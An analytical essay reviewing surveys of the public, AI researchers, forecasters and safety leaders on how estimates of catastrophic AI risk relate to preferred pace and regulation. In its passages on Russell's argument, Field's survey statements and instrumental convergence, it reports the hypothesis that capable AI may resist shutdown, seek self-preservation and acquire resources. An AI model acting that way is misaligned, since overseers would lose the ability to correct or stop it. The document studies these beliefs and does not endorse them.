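In this example, concern clearly goes with restraint. Being very concerned has a correlation of 0.34 with choosing "stop" and 0.28 with choosing either "stop" or "slow down". But its correlation with choosing "slow down" alone is -0.08, because that is the middle option. The most worried people often choose "stop" instead, and the least worried choose something milder. An analyst who used the 47% figure to measure restraint would conclude that worry hardly matters.

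The opposite problem arises when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Gallup found that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Guessing "yes" for every respondent would be right 97% of the time, and knowing their P(doom) could hardly improve on that. This ceiling effect limits the correlation between P(doom) and support for rules, even if the few who disagree are all unworried. A policy that almost nobody supports limits the correlation in the same way, which is called a floor effect.

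Gallup's respondents disagreed about who should write the rules: 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% would let each company write its own, with some choosing more than one. How risky people think AI is might predict their answers to this question, even though it can't predict whether they agree that rules should exist.

The size of the limit follows from the totals. If a share *p* of respondents hold a belief and a larger share *q* support a policy, the correlation is highest when everyone with the belief supports the policy:

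largest possible r = √(*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)))

If the policy has less support than the belief, *p* and *q* swap places. The limit is 1 only when the two shares are equal. For the Quinnipiac poll, the limit depends on whether an analyst counts everyone who was at least somewhat concerned or only those who were very concerned.

| Policy answer | Support | Largest r, at least somewhat concerned (73%) | Largest r, very concerned (38%) |
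|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails are very or somewhat important | 91% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Independent safety standards | 86% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Slow down or stop | 77% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The broad measure of concern fits "slow down or stop" best, and the narrow one fits "stop". Analysts can often raise the maximum possible correlation by using the strength of people's answers. For example, 91% of respondents called guardrails important, with 74% calling them very important and 17% somewhat important. Counting only "very important" raises the maximum correlation with the broad measure of concern from 0.52 to 0.97.

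Real correlations will usually be well below these limits, so the limits will matter less. Suppose that worry and the desire for restraint each follow a bell curve, that they correlate at 0.5, and that the four policy answers differ only in how much desire for restraint it takes to give them. The correlation between being at least somewhat concerned and giving each answer would then be between 0.25 and 0.31. For a question with 97% agreement, it would be about 0.18. So if a survey found a correlation of 0.5 with one policy in the middle range and 0.05 with another, the two questions would probably be measuring different attitudes, not just differing in strictness.

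A link between beliefs and policy preferences is easier to see when people disagree more about the policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center also published a cross-tabulation, which links answers from the same people. Among those who expected very positive effects from AI, 43% said "too little", compared with 83% of those who expected very negative effects. However, these expectations concern AI's effects in general rather than catastrophe, and the very positive group contained only 84 people.

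A policy question can also be about a different danger from the risk question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Both groups have reason to want safety standards, but someone in the larger group may give a low probability to AI escaping human control. The probabilities people give for that scenario could then predict support for standards poorly, even if support depends heavily on fear of some kind of harm from AI.

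Some survey questions can't show whether belief predicts policy preference because they ask about both at once. AIPI asked voters whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed, and 84% did. People who see no such risk but want Congress to act anyway can't express both views in one answer, and neither can people who see the risk but distrust Congress. A study of the link between belief and policy preference most needs to count these two groups.

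How well political party predicts policy preferences also depends on the question. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Maryland survey, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to favor compulsory testing, by 84% to 81%. The surveys took place about six months apart, under the same Republican president. A Republican can think the government has regulated AI enough, perhaps out of loyalty to the administration, and still want programs that decide on loans to be tested.

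## AI researchers: estimates of risk and preferred pace

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the risk of catastrophe and the pace of progress. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents as a whole were split fairly evenly between wanting slower and faster progress. The paper gives the two results separately, so readers can't tell whether the researchers with high estimates were the ones who wanted AI to slow down.

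### Preferred pace when everyone changes speed together

Grace and colleagues asked a random subset, about a quarter of the sample, which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. They had 675 answers after dropping 29 people who chose "other". They also asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with now. The percentages come from AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

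| | Preferred rate of progress | Priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious answer | Much slower: 4.8% | Much more: 34% |
| | Somewhat slower: 29.9% | More: 36% |
| Middle answer | Current speed: 26.9% | About the same: 22% |
| | Somewhat faster: 22.8% | Less: 6% |
| Least cautious answer | Much faster: 15.6% | Much less: 2% |

The instruction about equal speed removes the worry about rivals. In practice, a researcher who wants slower AI progress might oppose an American slowdown because Chinese companies would pull ahead, or oppose one at a careful company because a careless one would take its place. The instruction also removes a common reason for wanting more speed, since accelerating doesn't help beat a competitor who accelerates too. The answers should therefore correlate more strongly with risk estimates than answers about a real policy would. They are weak evidence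 of whether the same researchers would support a pause that only their own country observed.

Grace and colleagues didn't specify what would slow progress. It could be a law, an agreement between companies or a shortage of money, and a respondent who would welcome slower progress might object to a law. The baseline, "current speed", was also fast. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and 60% of respondents thought progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first.

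Some researchers probably wanted slower progress for reasons unrelated to extinction. Of the 1,345 respondents who rated eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about AI worsening economic inequality.

Support for more safety research was much broader, at 70%, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and gave examples such as making algorithms easier to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. Half the respondents also saw work on bias listed as an example, which made no difference to the answers. More safety research does not have to slow anything down, so AI researchers can support it without giving up much. Only 35% of respondents to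 the pace question wanted slower progress, so at least half of those who wanted more safety research would not have chosen a slower pace.

The other half of the sample read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell instead of the question about safety research. Russell argues that people can't specify their values exactly, and that a capable machine pursuing a slightly wrong goal will try to stay in existence and acquire resources. Of those who read it, 54% thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought the problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. At least 23% therefore considered the problem very important but didn't put it first, so even specialists who see a serious danger don't always think it should take priority.

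### What ESPAI's public data could show

Neither the paper nor its appendices cross-tabulate risk estimates with preferred pace. The appendices compare risk estimates by seniority, workplace, region of undergraduate study and how much respondents had thought about the subject. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the survey's forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. No published analysis appears to compare respondents' risk estimates with the pace they preferred.

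The totals show little about whether researchers with high risk estimates were more likely to want slower progress. The pace question went to a random subset of respondents, so about 38% of them should have given at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, as in the whole sample. About 35% of the subset wanted slower progress. These two groups could be entirely separate or overlap almost completely, so the share of researchers with high estimates who wanted slower progress could be anywhere from 0% to 91%.

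Unlike in many polls of the public, though, a strong link could appear in the answers to the pace question. The share of researchers who gave a high estimate is close to the share who want slower progress, so the correlation between the two could be as high as 0.93. The correlation between giving a high estimate and wanting more safety research could be at most 0.51, because 70% of researchers want more safety research and many of them must have given low estimates.

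Anyone could measure how strong the link is, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced free code for analysing them. According to AI Impacts' account of the methods, the survey software assigned questions independently at random at each stage, and nearly everyone answered both kinds of question about catastrophe. Almost all of the 675 people who chose a pace should therefore have given a probability for an extremely bad outcome. Roughly 320 of them should also have answered the general extinction question, and about 160 should have answered each of the versions about losing control and about the next 100 years.

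A sample of 675 people is enough for a fairly precise result. If the correlation were 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.37. An analyst could also compare support for slower progress between the roughly 260 people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and the 420 or so who gave it less. A gap of about eight percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

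The data also contain each person's probability of an extremely good outcome, which may matter just as much, since a researcher who expects great benefits has a reason to want faster progress. Comparing how well P(doom) predicts preferred pace on its own and together with this probability would show how much P(doom) leaves out.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

The most direct published evidence on researchers comes from a much smaller survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) correlated respondents' beliefs about AI risk with their views on when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research.

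Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or about 10%. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

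Respondents chose one of four positions on when to build AGI:

- never
- eventually, but not soon
- soon, but not as fast as possible
- as fast as possible (this option referred to "more powerful and more general systems" rather than AGI)

Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided, and about 36% of them preferred rapid development. No option had majority support across the professions.

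Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field wrote the statements by using a language model to extract common objections from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers, then rewording the nine most frequent. The table gives the share who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
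|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
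| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Despite the paper's title, Field didn't ask for a numerical probability of catastrophe. The closest item is the statement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", and whether respondents agree depends on what they think other people are claiming. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% may agree after reading predictions of 50%, while one who puts it at 1% may disagree after hearing colleagues dismiss it. The survey therefore links preferred pace to a belief about risk, but not to a stated probability.

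#### Two clusters of belief

Field drew a network in which a line joins two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The network included preferred timing and the five statements with the strongest correlations, and they formed two clusters.

Field calls one of these views "AI as a controllable tool". People who thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research. The other view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who held this view were more likely to work on safety and to know its theoretical terms.

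The statement about turning AIs off matters to the argument about catastrophe because an AI may resist a shutdown that would keep it from achieving its goal. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement an average rating of 3.4, slightly on the side of agreement, while those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8. The 1.6-point gap is about 1.2 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. Differences this large are uncommon in opinion research, but the comparison leaves out people who wanted AGI eventually, and including them would probably weaken the overall relationship.

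Field describes the correlation between preferred timing and views on the seriousness of the risk as one of the strongest in the data. Field's cut-off of 0.25 is low, since two answers correlated at that level share only 6% of their variation. The underlying attitudes may be more closely related, because measurement error weakens observed correlations. If each question had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of 0.5. Chance is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. The nine statements and the timing question form 45 pairs, and if all were unrelated, fewer than one pair on average would pass Field's test.

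Correlations between statements do not show that the experts themselves fall into two camps. Since 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These respondents hold one belief from the "tool" cluster and one from the "agent" cluster, which is sensible because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Many experts probably lie somewhere between the two views.

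The safety researchers may account for a good part of the correlations. There seem to have been only about seven of them, since the shares Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people better than 111, and all nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh. Their answers were extreme enough that the published averages imply a correlation of about -0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing that the risks are overstated. Most of them also wanted to delay AGI, so they would produce some link between risk belief and timing even if the academics and engineers showed none. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much of the link is left. They can't explain the off-switch gap in the same way, since most of them chose neither "soon" nor "never".

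#### Familiarity with safety research

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors.

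Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement with the "overstated" statement was -0.23. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature rather than from disagreeing with it.

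That may be true of some people, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers learn these terms as part of their job. ESPAI doesn't settle the matter. An appendix by Grace and colleagues reports that 71% of researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table there gives a median of 5% for both groups on what appears to be the same question. A group's median can't be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%, so unless the two tables define the groups differently, one of them contains an error.

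#### Readings that changed little

Field also tried to change respondents' minds. After they had rated the nine statements, each person read one of four passages, assigned at random:

- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a summary of the argument that advanced AI may pursue the wrong goals
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a warning about powerful technologies that is mostly about other fields
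- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which describes a dramatic near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison

They then rated the statements again. Agreement that the risks are overstated fell slightly, and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but both changes could have been due to chance. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, though it did not change their views noticeably more than the other passages did. Some objected to the reasoning rather than the conclusion. One complained that the passage "extrapolate[d] naively" from a graph, and said that the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

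The experiment was too small to support much confidence in Field's view that the small changes are a sign of robust worldviews among the experts. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, and comparisons between groups that small will usually miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations. The readings also took less than five minutes. Field repeated the nine statements afterwards but apparently not the question about when to build AGI, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether a change in risk belief alters the preferred pace.

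### Larger surveys of researchers

Earlier surveys had already shown that researchers disagree about catastrophe. A 2022 survey of people who published at computational linguistics conferences drew 327 respondents from a target population of 6,323. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate generative AI, reports that 58% considered AGI concerning. So at least 22% were concerned about AGI but did not find a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. Respondents could have called a catastrophe "plausible" whether they thought its probability was one in a thousand or close to certain, and neither figure shows what they wanted done.

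A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed far more people in June and July 2024 and published its first results the following spring. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The team invited 99,516 people and reports a response rate of 7.6%. That rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 4% of those invited ended up in the analysis. AI Impacts has criticized the survey on this point and for leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

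O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. They asked researchers to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, name their greatest worry, and agree or disagree with statements including "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey.

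About 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This shows which risk worried them most, not how likely they thought it was, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about the misuse of AI, which looks certain. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the written answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately, and a respondent afraid of losing control of AI could have ended up in any of them. Together, the four categories make up only about a tenth of the answers. Fewer respondents worried about pace, with under 2% mentioning the speed of development and 1% fearing that progress would stall.

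About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, even though they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Tech Brew (2025) adds that they were more likely to think that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The UCL result links belief in AGI to both worry about existential risk and support for fast development, but it doesn't show that the worried researchers were the ones who wanted speed. About 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named some other worry, and their enthusiasm could easily outweigh the caution of the remaining 5%. It would be easy to cross-tabulate each researcher's main worry with their view on fast development, although only about 130 people named existential risk.

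Other recent surveys of researchers mostly report overall percentages. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, while 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. At least 52% must therefore have opposed the pause but supported public control, which is also a severe restriction on companies. O'Donovan and colleagues report from the same survey that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

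O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. If so many researchers expect both great benefit and great harm from AI, their view of the risk alone can't indicate much about how fast they want it to arrive.

### Does the estimate drive the preferred pace?

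The link that Field found has at least two possible explanations. Researchers may estimate the danger and then choose a pace that suits it, or both answers may come from the same view of what AI is. A researcher who sees AI as a kind of software may find catastrophe hard to imagine and see no more reason to delay AI than other software, without basing either answer on the other.

Field's clusters are weak evidence for the shared picture. People's preferred timing went with their claims about the nature of AI, such as whether it will have goals or an effective off switch, but these claims are also obvious grounds for estimating the probability of catastrophe. A researcher who is confident in the off switch should give a lower probability, and could reasonably accept a faster pace because of it. A network of pairwise correlations would look much the same whether people's preferences came from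 the shared picture or from their estimates.

The size of the correlations could separate the two explanations. Suppose a survey measures how strongly each person sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, their estimate of the risk, and how slowly they want AI to develop. If the picture produces the other two answers and they have no further connection:

r(estimate, pace) = r(picture, estimate) × r(picture, pace)

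If the picture affects the preferred pace only by changing the estimate:

r(picture, pace) = r(picture, estimate) × r(estimate, pace)

Suppose researchers' picture of AI has a correlation of 0.6 with their risk estimate and 0.3 with their preferred pace. The correlation between estimate and pace should then be 0.18 if the picture influences each separately, and 0.5 if it influences the pace only through the estimate. A survey of about 100 people would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

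Measurement noise makes the test harder. If the survey measures respondents' picture of AI with a single question whose reliability is 0.5, the observed correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 understate the true ones. The picture alone would then produce a correlation of 0.36 between estimate and pace, rather than the 0.18 that the observed correlations imply. An analyst who ignored the noise would wrongly attribute the difference to the estimate's influence on pace. Averaging answers to several statements about the nature of AI would reduce the noise, and Field's data contain enough of them to try this.

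ESPAI's data would allow a larger test, with a cruder measure of how people picture AI. About half of the 675 people who chose a pace should also have read Russell's argument and rated the importance of the problem, so around 330 people would have answered about the risk, the pace and the nature of AI. People who rated the problem as highly important presumably find it believable that a capable machine would protect itself and gather resources, which is close to Field's "agent" view.

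The UCL survey casts doubt on whether a single scale, from seeing AI as a tool to seeing it as an agent, can explain the pace researchers prefer. Its respondents who believed AGI is coming tended to want faster development, while those in Field's survey who saw AI as an agent tended to want slower development. Researchers may disagree about both how powerful AI will become and whether people will be able to control it. Field's safety researchers rated the statement that existing methods can produce AGI more than a point higher than academics did, and they strongly doubted that people could simply switch such a system off. Most of the UCL respondents who expected AGI seem not to have shared that doubt about control.

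If this is right, researchers might divide roughly as in the table below. Its estimates and preferences are guesses about what would fit each view.

| View of advanced AI | Estimate of catastrophe | Preferred pace |
|---|---|---|
| It is far off or impossible | Very low | No strong preference |
| It is coming, and people will control it | Low to moderate | Fast |
| It is coming, and people may lose control | High | Slow |

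People with moderate estimates would then want more speed than people with very low ones, and only high estimates would go with caution. A single correlation would average the two trends and could be close to zero, even though risk estimates would still help predict preferences at the top of the range. Researchers analysing the ESPAI data should therefore check the preferred pace at several levels of risk, such as below 1%, 1-5%, 5-20% and above 20%, before relying on a single correlation.

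Researchers' jobs may also affect both answers. In the UCL survey, those who worked for companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and Field's industry respondents agreed most that the risks are overstated. People whose careers depend on rapid progress have a motive to believe it is safe. But Grace and colleagues, with a much larger sample than Field's, found a median extinction estimate of 5% in both industry and academia. If working for a company lowers people's estimates, the effect is too small to show up in the median.

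## Forecasters and AI safety specialists

The researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey gave their estimates in a short questionnaire. FRI asks its participants to work much harder on theirs, often with written reasons and repeated rounds. That care should make FRI's estimates the best available for testing whether P(doom) predicts policy preferences, but FRI has mostly asked people what will happen and seldom what anyone should do about it.

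### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's largest current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's 339 experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and weights the public's answers to match the US population.

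In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

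| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get an overall P(doom), a panelist would have to weight the estimate in each column by the probability of that kind of progress. LEAP's early figures can't be used as those weights, because in Wave 1 FRI asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the closest match in 2030. FRI at first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability, but corrected the wording after readers pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability.

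For policy, the gap between the slow-progress and rapid-progress columns is more useful than an overall P(doom). An expert who gives 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and who thinks a law could turn the rapid scenario into the slow one, would expect that law to cut the risk by up to eight percentage points. But FRI asked about slow progress from any cause. If AI runs into a technical limit, there may be no dangerous system for decades, whereas companies held back by a treaty may still know how to build one, and the treaty could collapse.

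The panelists' written reasons show that many considered policy when estimating the risk. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and a panelist who gives a low estimate for that reason may strongly support such rules.

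The second column of the table comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI also asked about a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A few weeks earlier, in Wave 8, it had asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

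| Group | Median chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | Expect a positive effect on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% | 69.8% |
| Experts | 62% | 57.5% |
| Public | 35% | 42.0% |

The superforecasters gave the highest chance of a serious incident and were also the most positive about AI, while the public was lowest on both. One possible explanation is that people who expect AI to be used everywhere expect it to do a lot of good and, at some point, to cause an incident that kills fifty people. These group comparisons don't show whether the individual panelists who expected an incident were also the optimistic ones, but they do suggest that a group with higher estimates won't necessarily be more hostile to AI.

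### Forecasting a policy and wanting it

In another Wave 9 question, FRI asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, which is a forecast about policy rather than a policy preference. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

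The panelists based their forecasts on what governments are likely to do. Those who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model and that the EU would gain new enforcement powers in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that companies' own restraint would replace state action, or that governments tend to regulate how people use a product after its release. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

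Someone who campaigns for release restrictions and someone who opposes them could both put the chance of restrictions at 50%. These forecasts could also correlate with P(doom) in either direction. The correlation could be positive if people who expect dangerous systems also expect governments to react to them, or negative if people who expect governments to act early think a catastrophe is unlikely for that reason. Neither correlation would show which policies people prefer.

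In a separate FRI survey about the economy, the policy economists supported most differed from the one they thought most likely to be adopted. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described six policies and asked respondents whether each should be implemented, how likely the United States was to adopt it by the end of 2026, and how it would affect economic growth and employment. Among economists, retraining displaced workers had the most support, at 72%. The policy they thought most likely was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding up AI. The median economist gave it a 15% chance of adoption, and 56% of economists supported it.

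Economists' support for policies did not follow the effects they expected either. The median economist thought that more generous unemployment insurance would change neither growth nor the share of adults in the labor force, yet 62% supported it, some of them because it would help keep society stable. They expected a federal job guarantee to increase labor force participation the most, but 14% supported it. The economists evidently cared about costs and goals that the forecasts left out, and the same is probably true of people judging policies against catastrophe.

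The survey's question about the Manhattan Project is the closest thing to a question about pace that superforecasters seem to have answered. Only 21% of them supported the project, compared with 45% of the public, and 45% of them supported a tax on heavy electricity use by AI. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI far below the specialists' figure, so going by P(doom), one would have expected them to be keener on speeding AI up. However, the sample was only 38 people, and they may have disliked the sales tax that would pay for the project.

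In other studies, experts estimated how well measures would work. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, the estimate fell to 0.4%. That drop of 1.1 percentage points means about 1,100 fewer expected deaths a year. The estimate is a large part of an argument for the safeguards, but not an endorsement of them, because the experts were not weighing those deaths against the costs. Likewise, in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 specialists rated 27 measures by effectiveness. A specialist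 can rate a measure as highly effective and still think it too expensive or too intrusive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's published summaries of LEAP Waves 1 to 4, 8 and 9 include no question about what governments or companies should do. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* summarizes Wave 4, which covered topics such as hiring, data centers and company valuations. Waves 5 to 7 covered geopolitics, the economy and robotics. Wave 10 covered AI's benefits and how much people value AI, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. This is a little closer to policy preferences, but people can value AI highly and still want it to develop slowly.

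### The persuasion tournament and its follow-up

The best-known careful estimates come from FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster ended up estimating a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI specialist 3%. Few changed their minds, although FRI paid participants for persuading others.

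Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI did win gold by then. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. So a government can't yet use track records to decide whether 0.38% or 3% should guide its policy.

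In 2023, between the tournament and that check, FRI brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate for a more intensive exercise, asking them to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. The most informative event they found could be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

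The main results of that project are probabilities and the reasons for them, not views on regulation or a pause. They suggest that the two groups would disagree more about a pause now than about the long run. The concerned group put the probability of the wider set of AI disasters over 1,000 years at 40%, close to the sceptics' 30%. A sceptic who sees little danger this century but a lot in the long run could, without contradiction, oppose a six-month pause and want governments to spend decades preparing for powerful AI. Neither a question about a pause nor P(doom) by 2100 would reveal that combination of views.

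### What safety leaders want more of

People who work on AI safety tend to give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and they ranged from 5% to 95%.

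The question did not mention AI, so these are not strictly estimates of P(doom) from AI. One attendee put most of their probability on the knock-on effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment more likely, but said a future without human control might not be bad. That person would have less reason to support efforts to prevent disempowerment than someone who gave the same estimate but considered the outcome bad.

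The organisers then asked whether people working on such risks should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from -2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI, the scenario most people associate with P(doom), scored -0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing such a takeover, and those who expected AGI later leaned towards fewer.

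The question was about the next dollar rather than total spending, which may explain why a group with a median of 25% wanted less spent on misaligned AI. An attendee could think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and also think the field already spends enough on it. One respondent wrote that their answers reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Some critics also thought the question was unclear about whether the total budget was fixed.

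Attendees could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significant extra resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy, while only 15% chose technical safety research. This suggests that many saw politics and company behavior as the bottleneck, but it doesn't show which laws they wanted. The organizers didn't offer a pause as a category. One attendee wrote that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should have been one, and would have given it "much more".

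The organisers published one correlation between individuals' answers. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates (r = -0.25). With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.48 to just above zero. The same data could show whether the people with the highest estimates were the ones who wanted more policy work, but the organisers don't appear to have published that comparison.

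### Selection into the field

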